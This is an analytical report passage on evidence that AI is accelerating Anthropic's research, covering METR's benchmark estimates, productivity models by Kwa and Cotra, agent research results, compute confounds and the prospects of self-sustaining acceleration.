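| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
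| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. METR suggested two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

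Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With only public models, someone could still argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows whether the points on such an index are equal in size. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property, so even "twice as fast" has no definite meaning until we choose a scale. The same difficulty affects Chalmers's argument about an intelligence explosion. METR's comparison still tells us something about how quickly Anthropic's models are mastering new benchmarks, but a doubling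 on this index does not necessarily mean a doubling in scientific usefulness.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR cited no decisive evidence for this judgement.

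Outsiders can't check how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to imply that the private case is stronger than the public one. But METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

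### What Claude does in Anthropic's research

Anthropic had already published some internal data in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude's success rate in work sessions on the most open-ended coding problems, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent.

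Anthropic gives each new model a more controlled test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

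Every model starts from the same code, so the task resembles a swap test, though Anthropic does not state whether each model had the same budget. The results are good evidence that newer models are better at this kind of design. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the possible speedup depends on how slow the code was at first. The 4-times speedup is what a person achieves in a working day, not the most a person could achieve. Making one small training program run 52 times as fast also does not speed up a whole research project by that much.

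In another project, agents running on Claude had to do research as well as speed up code. They worked on how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured the result as

share of the gap closed = (result − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would close half the gap.

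Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also spent 800 hours on it, while two people working ordinary hours would spend about 80 in a week. The most important limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents may have found methods that suited the experiment better than they suited the underlying problem. Even so, an AI company can afford many more searches of this length using agents than it could by hiring people.

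### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as much code per day as they had before 2025. Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate the real gain. Some of Kwa's colleagues there disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

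Suppose that a researcher's output, Y, depends on the amount of code, c, and the amount of other work, o, such as thinking and interpreting results:

Y = c^β · o^(1−β).

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI agents arrived. If the amount of code increases by a factor of M and the other work doesn't change, output increases by a factor of M^β. Kwa took β to be 0.5, so with M = 8, output increases by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI would then be as useful as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

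This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. Kwa also varied σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code can replace other kinds of work.

| σ | Code per hour of coding, compared with before | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
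| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

When σ is 0.5, extra code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They could produce eight times as much code only if AI made them extremely fast at it. When σ is 3, they spend nearly the whole day coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The overall gain is similar either way, partly because eight happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), the increase in code output at which the effect of σ almost cancels out.

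The table is based on the assumption that a line of code is as useful as before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At a middle value of 1.83, eight times as many lines would be equivalent to about 4.4 times as much code written without AI, and researchers would be only about twice as productive.

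Some of the extra code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to draw diagrams of all the tasks in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa considers all these effects plausible but still thinks coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate.

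Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

speed of research = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If labour becomes 2.83 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research becomes 1.77 times as fast. So eight times as much code could mean less than twice as much progress, even if every line were useful.

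Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding that progress had doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If better software and more computing power for training normally contribute equally to progress, and only software speeds up, its contribution must triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software progress in turn depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, tripling it takes 9 times as much labour (3²). Cotra's initial range was 4 to 9 times. Because improvements also become harder to find, Cotra's final guess was about 10 times.

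Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of research would take only 3.5 times as much labour. The two calculations differ by a factor of nearly three, mainly because Cotra treats training compute separately and allows for the growing difficulty. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but such reports are a weak check on either number.

Developers in the experiment that Kwa used for the length of AI-written code thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Inexperience with AI was part of the reason, so Anthropic's staff may judge their own speed more accurately. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees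 4x more productive* asks for basic details about the poll, including the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

METR (2026) had raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low at that time, but thought the survey did little to support that conclusion.

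### Choosing what to do next

Writing code and running experiments are useful only if someone chooses worthwhile experiments. Anthropic tested models on this skill using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could also see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better.

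Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the newer model's lead over the human choices is probably not just luck.

But Anthropic picked these cases because the person's choice had turned out badly, so the test is a poor comparison between Claude and people. A chess commentator who looks only at a champion's blunders will often find a better move, but that doesn't make the commentator a better player. The test is more useful for comparing models with one another, since they were all tested on the same cases, although the judge might rate choices more highly when they resemble its own.

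METR's tests of research judgement gave less encouraging results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on work related to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its existing set, which measures how long a task takes a person and whether a model can complete it. On the original tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

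In one of the judgement tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

The failure to design useful evaluations matters particularly for self-improvement, because a system that improves by checking its work depends on good checks. If AI can't write those checks, people will have to. The second result is weaker evidence about whether a model could run a laboratory, because philosophy is further from AI research.

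Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. New designs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, AI with mediocre judgement could still speed up most of the work. But someone has to notice which experiments are worth following up, and that could become the bottleneck as experiments multiply.

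### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in the compute used to train models did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but the chips that researchers use for experiments could still explain some of it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Counting those chips would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

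Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If labour and computing power for experiments both double, research becomes twice as fast. If only labour doubles, research becomes about 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), which is less than half the gain. It is not obvious how to divide the credit, though, since the company may have bought the extra chips only because AI could make good use of them.

Anthropic could afford more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Anthropic could also hire more people, but Cotra writes that the human workforce has kept growing at about the same rate as before, so hiring would contribute to progress but wouldn't explain why it sped up.

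A stronger alternative explanation is that AECI scores rose faster because people found a better way to train models, with little help from AI. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and AECI mostly measures tasks of that kind. METR thinks factors other than AI probably did influence the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued.

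The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later one look fast. Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress if analysts treat ability as flat between releases. It handled the dates in several ways in its own analysis to guard against this.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with all the data it provides. The company recently sold shares to the public, and it chose what to publish in its essay and what to redact from METR's assessment. Partway through the assessment, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague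 reviewed that person's work.

In August 2026, Anthropic understated how much AI was speeding up its research, though a company selling AI might want to exaggerate what its products can do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

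Anthropic's safety policy used a factor of 2 as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore had reasons to prefer both a high number and a low one, so suspicion of its motives does not indicate which way the estimate is wrong.

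### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Each gain makes the next one come sooner only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and a doubled pace does not show that it does. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the link in the loop from better models to more research labour now looks much stronger than expected. The link from more labour to more total research effort looks only slightly stronger, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow research. METR's finding counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips would limit progress to several times today's pace.

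The last link, from research effort to better models, also looks a little stronger. If AI did not cause the acceleration, the likely explanation is that each unit of research effort now yields more, unless hiring or computing power for experiments sped up a lot. Higher yields would themselves strengthen the loop. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

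### What people still do

People at Anthropic still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach is a dead end. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". People also review code, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automated reviewer already checks every proposed change. When Anthropic ran it on past code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website.

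None of this evidence depends on Claude being self-aware. The measurements cover code, benchmark scores and experiments, and none compares models with more self-knowledge to models with less. When Claude speeds up a training program, it is working on code for another model, which requires no more insight into Claude's weights than a human engineer has. In the test of next steps, each model chose what to do from a written record of the work so far, which a person or another model could also have read.

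Self-assessment might become more useful as people review a smaller share of an AI's work. Suppose Claude writes 100 changes a day and people have time to read 20. If Claude could tell which 20 were most likely to contain mistakes, reviewers would catch far more mistakes than if they chose at random. As with choosing tasks, this would not require introspection, because a separate program could flag the same changes by reading the code.
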